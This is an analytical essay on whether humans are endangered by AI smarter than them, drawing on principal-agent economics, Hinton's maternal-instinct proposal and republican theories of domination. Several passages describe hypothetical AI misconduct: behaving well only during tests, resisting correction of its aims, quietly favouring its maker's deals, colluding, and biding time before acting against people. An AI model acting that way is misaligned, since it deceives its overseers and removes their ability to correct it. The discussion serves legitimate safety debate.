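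*The case for AI property rights* (2026) offers a reason why the terms might last even after human labour became worthless. AI systems would want secure property for themselves, and if some of them robbed humans, the others would have to worry that they could be next. Similarly, the other 49 American states could easily defeat Alaska and take its wealth of about $1 trillion, but they don't, largely because doing so would destroy everyone's trust in property.

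Reliance on shared courts and contracts wouldn't restrain a single AI that was stronger than everyone else combined, because it would have no rivals to fear. Nor would it restrain AI systems that could coordinate well enough to rob humans and still trust each other. *The case for AI property rights* discusses both possibilities and judges that humans would be safer if many different AI systems joined the economy gradually, so that they came to depend on the same courts and contracts.

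Alaskans have votes and relatives in the other states, so the history of the Cherokee is closer to the case that worries people. By the 1820s many Cherokee in the south-eastern United States farmed like their white neighbours, and the nation had a written constitution and treaties with the federal government. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia had no authority over their land. Soldiers drove them out in 1838 anyway, and thousands died. According to *The case for AI property rights*, the removal did Americans serious harm, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust their promises and made the later Indian Wars worse. But white Americans went on buying and selling land with confidence, including former Cherokee land.

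## Less intelligent parties that direct more intelligent ones

Trade and law protect a weaker party only while the stronger one needs it or fears the consequences of harming it. A stronger party that cared about the weaker one would protect it without either reason. Geoffrey Hinton thinks this kind of care from AI systems is humanity's best hope, and his example is a mother's care for her baby.

In August 2025 Hinton told Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, that a baby controlling its mother is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. According to Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, he thought technology companies were wrong to try to keep AI submissive, because systems much smarter than people would find ways round any restriction. They might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old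 with sweets. He wanted developers to build "maternal instincts" into AI so that it would still care about people once it was far smarter than them. He admitted that he didn't know how to do this technically.

In an interview that December, TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton said he had held this idea for only a few months. The technology news site BetaKit reported that, at a conference in Toronto in 2026, he said people should think of AI systems as their mothers, and that only caring AIs could protect them from rogue ones. He called this "the best I can do here, so far". By October he was warning that humanity would be "toast" without caring AI. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) points out that researchers have no reliable method for producing such care.

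Fei-Fei Li, an old friend of Hinton's, told CNN the day after his 2025 speech that this was "the wrong way to frame it". She had said in a 2024 interview with Issues in Science and Technology, *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, that tools have no independent values. If that is true of AI, there is no second party for humans to control, and Hinton's question doesn't arise. This is harder to accept after agents broke into outside computers in 2026, because nobody had wanted them to. Li also has a moral objection: nobody should ever give up human dignity and agency. That objection would remain even if Hinton's plan worked perfectly, because humans would have no more say over AI than a baby has over how its mother runs the house.

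### How much a baby controls

A crying baby can get its mother out of bed, but she decides what it eats, where it lives and when to carry it away from the stairs. The baby has a strong influence on her attention and very little power over what happens. The relationship goes well mostly because she already wants the baby to be safe and healthy, so it is more an example of a stronger party with benevolent aims than of control by the weaker one.

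Those aims evolved because a baby carries half its mother's genes, and mothers who ignored their babies' cries left fewer descendants. AI systems and humans have no such genetic link. Pets are a slightly more encouraging case. A cat can get its owner up at five to feed it, so human attachment can evidently extend to other species, though people also abandon many cats.

In *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, Dupré doubts that maternal instinct exists in the form Hinton needs. Many mothers don't bond with their babies immediately, and attachment often develops over months of looking after them. Hinton himself mentioned that social pressure helps keep mothers caring. If care is partly learned, that is encouraging for anyone hoping to train it into a machine, but it also makes care less dependable than the word "instinct" suggests. When a human mother can't cope, a father,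 a grandparent or a court can step in because they are about as capable as she is.

### Cleverer servants

Hinton's "only" is too strong, because people often direct others who know more or reason better than they do. Some parasites even direct animals far more intelligent than they are.

| Who directs | Whom | What keeps the more able party in line | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies | Mothers | Evolved attachment, social pressure | Neglect |
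| Clients | Lawyers | Professional law, reputation, other lawyers | The client can't tell bad advice from good |
| Elected politicians | Scientists | Funding, law, shared aims | Scientists keep quiet about what they know |
| Owners | Managers | Pay, auditors, the threat of dismissal | Managers hide losses |
| Parasites | Hosts | A physical mechanism inside the host | The host evolves resistance |

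In July 1945, 70 scientists working on the atomic bomb in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use it on Japan without first offering public terms of surrender. The petition apparently never reached him, and three weeks later the United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima. Few politicians could have followed the physics, but the government owned the laboratories and the army had the bombs. Most of the scientists also wanted the Allies to win. In 1954 the government withdrew the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb, partly because he had opposed building a hydrogen bomb.

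Such arrangements broke down at the energy company Enron, where managers hid billions of dollars of debt while the auditors approved the accounts. In early 2001 a journalist and some investors read the published accounts and began to ask how the company made its money. By the time Enron went bankrupt that December, shareholders had lost nearly everything. Although the managers knew far more about the business than the shareholders did, an outsider with ordinary training could still see that something was wrong.

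The gap in intelligence is narrow in all these human cases. A lawyer is a specialist, but the client could have studied law too, and a client who suspects bad advice can have a second lawyer read the file. When one side has far more general intelligence than the other, as a mother does compared with her baby, the relationship doesn't involve contracts or auditors.

Parasites are the real exception. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* has no brain, but it makes an infected ant climb a plant and lock its jaws on a leaf, where the ant dies and the fungus releases its spores. A fossil leaf from Germany has bite marks suggesting that fungi were already doing this 48 million years ago. The fungus controls the ant completely, but only for this purpose. It does so through an evolved mechanism that acts on the ant's body and that the ant cannot detect or remove.

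### The price of hidden knowledge

Economists study these relationships with the principal–agent model, in which one party, the principal, hires another, the agent, to act for her. Problems arise from incentives and hidden information together. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) explains that if both sides have the same information, the principal can in theory write a contract that makes an agent with different goals do what she wants. Even an agent who shares her goals may do something she doesn't want because they know different things.

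Suppose a town wants a road. The first kilometre is worth $200,000 to it and the second $120,000. The only builder's costs are either $60,000 or $100,000 a kilometre, with equal probability, and only the builder knows which. If the town knew too, it would order two kilometres and pay exactly what they cost. It would gain $200,000 from a cheap builder and $120,000 from an expensive one, or $160,000 on average.

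The town could ask the builder about its costs, but a builder with low costs would gain by claiming high ones. Ray (2012), in *Microeconomics 2*, gives the example of a public utility that overstates its costs to its regulator for this reason. The town must therefore make an offer that does not depend on an honest answer.

| The town's offer | Cheap builder | Expensive builder | Town's average gain |
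|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 for 2 km | Builds 2 km, profit $80,000 | Builds 2 km, no profit | $120,000 |
| Either $100,000 for 1 km or $160,000 for 2 km | Builds 2 km, profit $40,000 | Builds 1 km, no profit | $130,000 |
| $120,000 for 2 km | Builds 2 km, no profit | Refuses | $100,000 |

The town does best by offering a choice of two contracts. A cheap builder would make $40,000 from either one, so an extra dollar for the longer road is enough to make it choose that contract. The $40,000 is an information rent, the extra pay an agent gets because it knows something the principal doesn't. The town also gives up a second kilometre from the expensive builder, although it would have been worth $20,000 more than it cost. On average the town loses $20,000 in rent and $10,000 in value from the unbuilt road, so it is $30,000 worse off than if it had known the builder's costs.

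The builder's intelligence makes no difference to this result. The builder can only refuse, build one kilometre or build two, and finding the best option takes just subtraction, so a more intelligent builder would also make $40,000.

### Do cleverer agents ruin their principals?

Robin Hanson used this feature of the model in a 2019 Overcoming Bias post, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, which responded to Paul Christiano's account of a gradual AI catastrophe. In that account, AI systems become extremely good at goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or few complaints to the police, and those measures drift away from what people want. Some systems also come to seek influence for themselves, until humans can no longer change the direction of society.

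Hanson read this as a claim that principals end up far worse off as their agents get cleverer. He found no support for it in a very large economics literature. Economists have found that agents are harder to manage when they can hide more of what they know and do, when results are noisy, when nobody else can do the same job, and when agents can easily coordinate with one another. They have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Most of their models assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in those models are modest. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to run the kingdom, and doubted that the child would do worse by choosing abler ones.

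This claim depends heavily on the condition "other things being equal", which may not hold. A more intelligent agent is probably better at hiding what it does, and copies of one AI system may find it much easier to coordinate than human contractors would. Both are on Hanson's own list of things that make agents harder to manage.

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong responded with examples of real child monarchs who were deposed in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*. Edward V of England became king in 1483, aged twelve. His uncle Richard, the official protector of the realm, took the crown within three months, and the boy disappeared. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study agents whom strong institutions will punish, whereas these agents could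 escape punishment.

A list of deposed children is a biased sample, as a reader of Armstrong's post objected. Advisers have overthrown plenty of adult rulers too, so the question is whether children lose their thrones more often. Louis XIV became king of France at the age of four. His chief minister, Cardinal Mazarin, ran the country for most of the next eighteen years and became immensely rich, but Louis kept his crown and took full control when Mazarin died. Mazarin was an Italian with no claim to the throne, while Richard was Edward V's uncle and had one. The difference between the two men seems to be how much they could gain by betrayal, and there is no reason to think Richard was cleverer.

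### Principals who are outclassed

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in 2020, in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*. They asked Christiano whether his story required enormous rents, and he said it didn't. In his story, AI systems would earn rents of an ordinary size, save them and eventually have more influence than humans. The damage would come from what they did with that influence, which the principal-agent model doesn't cover. Carlier and Davidson compare this to an employee who buys a gun with her wages and later shoots her employer, a harm that economists wouldn't count as a rent.

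Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky described a more sudden kind of failure, in which an AI does something its makers never thought of while carrying out its task. Stuart Russell's example is a system told to stop the oceans becoming more acidic. It invents a catalyst that does so very quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people suffocate. Almost all principal–agent models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they rule out this kind of accident and can't be evidence that it won't happen.

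The road example has the same gap. Suppose the builder discovers a concrete that costs $10,000 a kilometre, passes the town's inspection and crumbles after five years. The builder can then take the $160,000 contract and make $140,000. A cleverer builder is more likely to discover such a concrete. Economists can add the bad concrete to the list of possible actions, and a few have built models of principals who are unaware of something. But someone has to think of the concrete before adding it to a model, and the town didn't think of it.

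Carlier and Davidson also looked for models in which the agent reasons better than the principal. They searched extensively and asked several specialists, and found two papers. One reader complained that they had not explained how they searched, so others couldn't check what they might have missed. Carlier and Davidson add that slight changes in assumptions often completely change the results in this field, and that most models assume a court can enforce the contract.

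Hanson replied that they had misreported him. He had said only that people who think AI is radically different must argue for that view, not that the literature provides strong evidence against Christiano's story. He also thought their complaint could apply to any theory, since every theory makes assumptions. He pointed out that real principals are unaware of many things, and that economists' models still describe real contracts fairly well.

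Hanson has a reasonable case about contracts between people, and Carlier and Davidson concede that unawareness on the scale Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine would be unlike anything in past experience. But the second species argument concerns a much larger capability gap than any human employer has faced. Two papers are far too few to show that less intelligent principals are safe, and the theory doesn't show that they are doomed. Carlier and Davidson suggest that new models could at least estimate the size of the rents AI agents would earn, which would help show how quickly they might accumulate wealth.

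### Would the same safeguards work on AI?

Parental care evolved over millions of generations in which neglected offspring died. Developers would have to produce something similar by training, and a system that behaved kindly in training might not actually care. Hinton raised this problem himself in October 2026 at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, he spoke of a "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker whose vehicles detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. An AI could similarly recognise a test of its kindness and behave more kindly during it.

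Hinton has a good answer to the worry that a superintelligence would simply delete its care for people. He said a mother may long to sleep through her baby's crying, but she wouldn't choose to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. A coffee robot would resist a new goal by the same reasoning, but here the resistance would benefit humanity. A superintelligence would protect a slightly mistaken kind of care just as firmly, so developers would have to get that care right before the system became strong enough to refuse corrections.

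Someone could also exploit the care. A cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest calls so fast that it sounds like a whole brood, and the warblers keep feeding it even when it is several times their weight. Mothers also favour their own children. Russell worried that a robot loyal only to its owner might steal from strangers for her. Hanson replied, in his review of Russell's book for Overcoming Bias, that if nearly everyone had such a robot, the others would watch for cheating and act together to discourage it. That is plausible if the robots are about equally capable and don't collude.

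Law and the threat of replacement work only if the people enforcing them can still tell when someone is deceiving them. In a simple case from *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a user asks an AI agent to buy an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 but buys it at $450, because the company behind the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. A human agent who did this would breach a legal duty of loyalty. The user can catch the AI by looking up the price, but could not as easily check its advice on a vaccine or a twenty-year economic plan. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

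Some work is much easier to check than to do. A computer can verify every line of a mathematical proof, whoever wrote it, and a town can wait five years before paying for its road. Delaying payment would have stopped the builder with the bad concrete even if nobody in the town understood concrete. Delaying payment works less well against irreversible harm, such as the loss of oxygen in Russell's example.

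People can also use trusted, weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimated that in four test games, with a gap of 400 Elo points between the two systems, this would succeed about 9% to 52% of the time, depending on the game, and less often for stronger systems.

Developers can inspect an AI system's internal workings and retrain it, which no client can do to a lawyer. This control is closer to the fungus's hold on the ant than to an employment contract, but a sufficiently intelligent system, unlike the ant, might understand what the developers were doing. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) also predicts that AI agents will still have some hidden information even if people can observe their internal states, since people can see a state without knowing what it means.

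Dismissal is a threat only if the principal can manage without the agent. A client can easily change lawyers, but a country whose ports an AI had run for thirty years might have nobody left who knew how to run them. Hinton told Egan in August 2026 that people may be able to make AI benevolent "because we're still in control". Likewise, people can set up the other safeguards much more easily while they still understand the work well enough to take it back.

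## What "inherently dangerous" can mean

American courts call some kinds of work, such as blasting rock with explosives, inherently dangerous, although most blasts hurt nobody. They mean that the danger comes from the nature of the work, however careful the workers are. The claim that it is inherently dangerous to be less intelligent than another party could mean something similar, but it has at least three possible meanings:

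- The less intelligent party always comes to harm.
- It usually comes to harm.
- It is exposed to harm that it can't prevent, whether or not the harm ever happens.

These are claims about the relationship in general, whereas dependence, probable harm and destruction are predictions about AI in particular.

A well-kept dog is a counterexample to the claim that being less intelligent than another species always leads to harm. It is much less intelligent than its owner and depends on them for almost everything, but it may live comfortably for fifteen years. One example can't refute the claim that harm is usual, but the evidence for that claim is mixed. Gorillas have lost a great deal by sharing a world with humans, while ants have not. The word "inherent" also describes harm poorly when the harm depends on circumstances such as competition for land.

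The claim about exposure is true even of a well-kept dog. In the first week of the Second World War, vets and animal charities killed around 400,000 of London's cats and dogs at their owners' request. The owners feared air raids and food shortages, and a government leaflet had told them that this was the kindest course if they couldn't find the animals a home elsewhere. A month earlier, many of these pets had probably been as safe and comfortable as any in the world. The owners chose this because their situation had changed, not because they had become cruel, and the animals had no say in the decision.

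### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has a theory of why exposure matters even if nothing bad ever happens. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) defines freedom as not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. Pettit takes the idea from Roman writers, who thought that a slave with a kindly master was still unfree, because he could do as he liked only with the master's permission.

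Pettit also compares freedom with a corridor of open doors. If a doorkeeper can shut any of them whenever he likes, people walk through only with his permission, even if he never shuts one. Pettit's modern examples include a husband whose society gives him powers that his wife lacks, and an employer who can dismiss staff at will. Even if the husband wishes he didn't have these powers, his wife still depends on his continued goodwill.

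Pettit calls this relationship domination. Under a 1996 definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. A judge can also interfere in people's lives, but not at will, because the law limits the sentence and a higher court can overturn it. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this definition to today's AI.

In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applies this theory to superintelligence. He argues that people would not be safe just because developers had made such a system friendly. Pets with kind owners are still pets, he writes, and humans would have reason to flatter a friendly superintelligence in case it changed its mind. Even if the system asked people what they wanted before it acted, they couldn't stop it if it ignored the answer. In a democracy, by contrast, the ultimate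 check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it. Sparrow therefore thinks that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously has a strong reason to halt the research that might produce it.

Critics of Pettit's definition of freedom, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, argue that a master's power takes away freedom only to the extent that he is likely to use it. On their view, the danger of living under a superintelligence depends on how likely it is to interfere.

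### An override that nobody can use

On Pettit's theory, people under a powerful institution can still be free if they control it together. Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) asks whether laws could give people that kind of control over a superintelligence. He imagines a favourable case in which the system at least tries to do its job and has authority over a single area, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. Governments can suspend or abolish its role and must renew it at regular intervals.

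Rost compares this with institutions that people already give power to. A central bank sets interest rates without asking voters, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. The Roman Republic gave a dictator almost complete power in an emergency, for six months at most. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis and resigned after sixteen days. Rost thinks the system worked because a dictator's advantage over other Romans was limited and he would suffer if he broke the rules. Four centuries later Julius Caesar, who had a loyal army, took the title of dictator for life.

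With a central bank, one safeguard can make up for another. If the bank explains itself badly, legislators can still replace its governor. Rost argues that with a superintelligence the safeguards would fail together, because they all depend on people being able to judge the system's performance. He concludes that a formal right to override the system would not be enough if people could not use it in practice. The system's authority would also tend to grow, because each time it outperformed a human institution, legislators would have a sensible reason to give it another task.

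People can hold a formal right without the power to use it. From 1603, Japan's emperors officially appointed the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled the country, but for more than 250 years no emperor could dismiss one. The court abolished the office in 1868, when it had the support of the armies of two powerful domains, Satsuma and Chōshū.

Rost's argument is partly circular. He calls the gap between people and AI "radical" when people can no longer judge the AI for themselves, so their oversight then fails almost by definition. He discusses a related objection, that standards drawn from democratic theory were bound to rule out a superintelligence, and answers that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. His answer shows that the standards don't rule out everything, but not that any real AI system would create such a gap. People can also judge many things by results, as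 passengers judge an airline by its safety record without understanding jet engines. Rost accepts this, and suggests limiting AI to areas where people can assess the outcome and using several systems to check one another.

### Is losing control bad in itself?

In *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three ways people could lose power to AI. AI would dominate people if it had illegitimate power over them. It would incapacitate them if it took away their ability to build good lives, for instance by taking the land and energy they need. It would disenfranchise them if it decided the direction of civilisation without any influence from them. Bales mostly leaves open whether each of these would be bad, but his examples help with that question.

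Incapacitation is bad by almost any standard, but power over others is not always bad. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and who plays where. The coach does this with the players' consent and for their benefit, and they can leave the team, so nobody would say that the coach disempowers them.

Disenfranchisement is the hardest case. Suppose humans kept the Earth and lived well on it, while AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy and decided what happened there. Humanity would have no say in almost all of civilisation, although nobody's life would have to be worse. People who value control only for what it brings would have little to regret, unless the AI systems used the galaxy badly. Bales doesn't settle whether this would count as disempowerment. He adds that if AI systems deserved moral consideration, it might be fair for them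 to have most of the influence once they existed, but that wouldn't make creating them a good idea.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) takes the opposite view, that losing autonomy would itself be an existential loss because it would make humans more like slaves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people might keep control of what they care about without controlling AI systems directly.

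In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), the philosopher Morgan Luck suggests that people might lose very little by having the right kind of master. He points out that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God, who could interfere in anyone's life and whom nobody could overthrow. People who hope that God exists evidently don't think that being dominated is always bad. Luck also imagines a future in which decadent humans attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. He thinks a superintelligence that could stop them would be better than one that always had to obey, even though it would dominate them. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to stop them for the right reasons.

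The comparison with God assumes that the more powerful being is good, which is in doubt for AI. Luck uses a definition on which God always does what is best, so believers who accept it have nothing to fear from God's power. A superintelligence would be good only if its developers made it so, and people might not be able to tell whether they had. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent.

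Bermuda is a more ordinary example of a dependent that seems to lose little. Parliament in London can make laws for this prosperous British territory, yet its voters rejected independence by nearly three to one in 1995. Britain does use its power over such places. In 2009 it suspended the elected government of another territory, the Turks and Caicos Islands, over suspected corruption, and elections didn't return until 2012. But Bermudians can hold another vote if they change their minds. Their choice suggests that people may happily accept dependence when they can leave it, which is different from accepting it permanently.

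### How a small yearly chance adds up

People who don't value control for its own sake may still want it as insurance against a stronger party. The value of that insurance depends on how likely the stronger party is to become harmful, and on whether that likelihood falls over time.

Suppose the stronger party treats the weaker one well, but each year there is a 1% chance that it turns harmful. The chance that it stays kind for a whole century is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that it turns harmful at some point is about 63%. If the yearly chance instead halves every decade, from 1% in the first ten years to 0.5% in the next ten and so on, the chance that it turns harmful within the century is about 18%.

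| Years | Chance of harm so far, if the yearly chance stays at 1% | Chance of harm so far, if it halves every decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 50 | 39% | 18% |
| 100 | 63% | 18% |
| 500 | 99% | 18% |

These figures are invented to show what the conclusion depends on, and are not estimates of the danger from AI. If the yearly chance of harm never falls, harm becomes almost certain eventually, however kind the stronger party is at the start. If the yearly chance falls fast enough, the total chance levels off, and the weaker party could live under the stronger one forever with a fairly good chance of never being harmed.

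There are reasons to expect either pattern. Human masters die or run out of money, so the risk to the people under them never goes away. When Thomas Jefferson died in 1826, he left large debts, and the following January his heirs put 130 of the people he had enslaved up for auction. An AI system wouldn't grow old, and if it cared about people it would have reason to protect that care, just as the mother in Hinton's analogy would keep the instinct that wakes her when her baby cries. But if developers kept replacing the system with new versions, something could go wrong with each replacement.

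A yearly chance may also be the wrong way to describe the danger. If an AI system had never cared about people and was only waiting until it was strong enough to act against them, the outcome would have been settled at the start. Fifty years of good behaviour would then be much less reassuring than the table suggests.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said, "Once the computers got control, we might never get it back" (quoted in Sparrow). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise defines permanent disempowerment as people losing their influence over the future with no realistic way of ever restoring it. Depending on AI or temporarily handing it decisions doesn't count.

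Suppose again that the stronger party has a 1% chance of turning harmful each year, which is an invented figure. If the weaker party can always put things right within a year, it can expect about one bad year in a century. If it never can, every year after the change is bad, so it can expect about 37 bad years in the first century and almost only bad years in the long run.

A well-meaning superintelligence could correct some of its own mistakes. If it gave people a medicine that turned out to harm them, it would stop. But it would have no reason to correct a mistake in its aims. A system that cared a little too much about people's safety and too little about their freedom might forbid mountaineering, then motorcycles, then anything else that sometimes kills people, and it would think it was doing well. Humans could see the problem, but they couldn't fix it without the power to change the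 system.

This gives people a reason to hand over control slowly, because they can always give up more of it later but may be unable to take it back. The reason isn't decisive, because the harm from delay may also be permanent, as when people die of a disease that a superintelligence would have cured.

### States and nuclear weapons

One objection is that humans already live with this kind of exposure. A modern state could imprison or kill almost any of its citizens, and the leaders of a few countries could destroy most of the world's cities within hours. Most people have no vote in any country with nuclear weapons, yet they don't regard their lives as a disaster.

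Pettit accepts that any state strong enough to protect its citizens from one another is probably strong enough to dominate them. His remedy is for citizens to share control of the state through elections, courts, a free press and the right to protest. Even dictators depend on people who may stop obeying. Nicolae Ceaușescu had ruled Romania for 24 years when protests began in December 1989, and he fell within about a week, after the army changed sides. A superintelligence with machines to do its work would not depend on people's obedience.

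Nuclear weapons are a better comparison, because nobody outside a few governments has any control over them. But they support the claim that exposure is dangerous. In September 1983 a Soviet computer showed five American missiles approaching, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Governments have spent decades trying to reduce the danger, and the number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. They could do this because people still controlled the weapons. Leaders with nuclear weapons also have reason to fear a nuclear war, which would probably kill them and their families, whereas an AI system might survive a catastrophe that killed humans.

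Superintelligent AI would add to the danger people already face from one another. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race to build it would make war between the great powers more likely, partly because countries might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and would add the danger of losing control of the AI. Most people would still be in danger if humans kept control. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out that whoever controlled such a system could use it to dominate everyone else.

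The objection's strongest point is that humans would still be in danger if they did not depend on AI. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could also help countries verify compliance with arms control agreements. Suppose, to use another invented figure, that the chance of a catastrophe with humans in charge were 0.5% a year, or about 39% over a century. Humans would then be safer in charge than under an AI with a constant 1% annual chance of turning harmful, but less safe than under one whose chance halved every decade.
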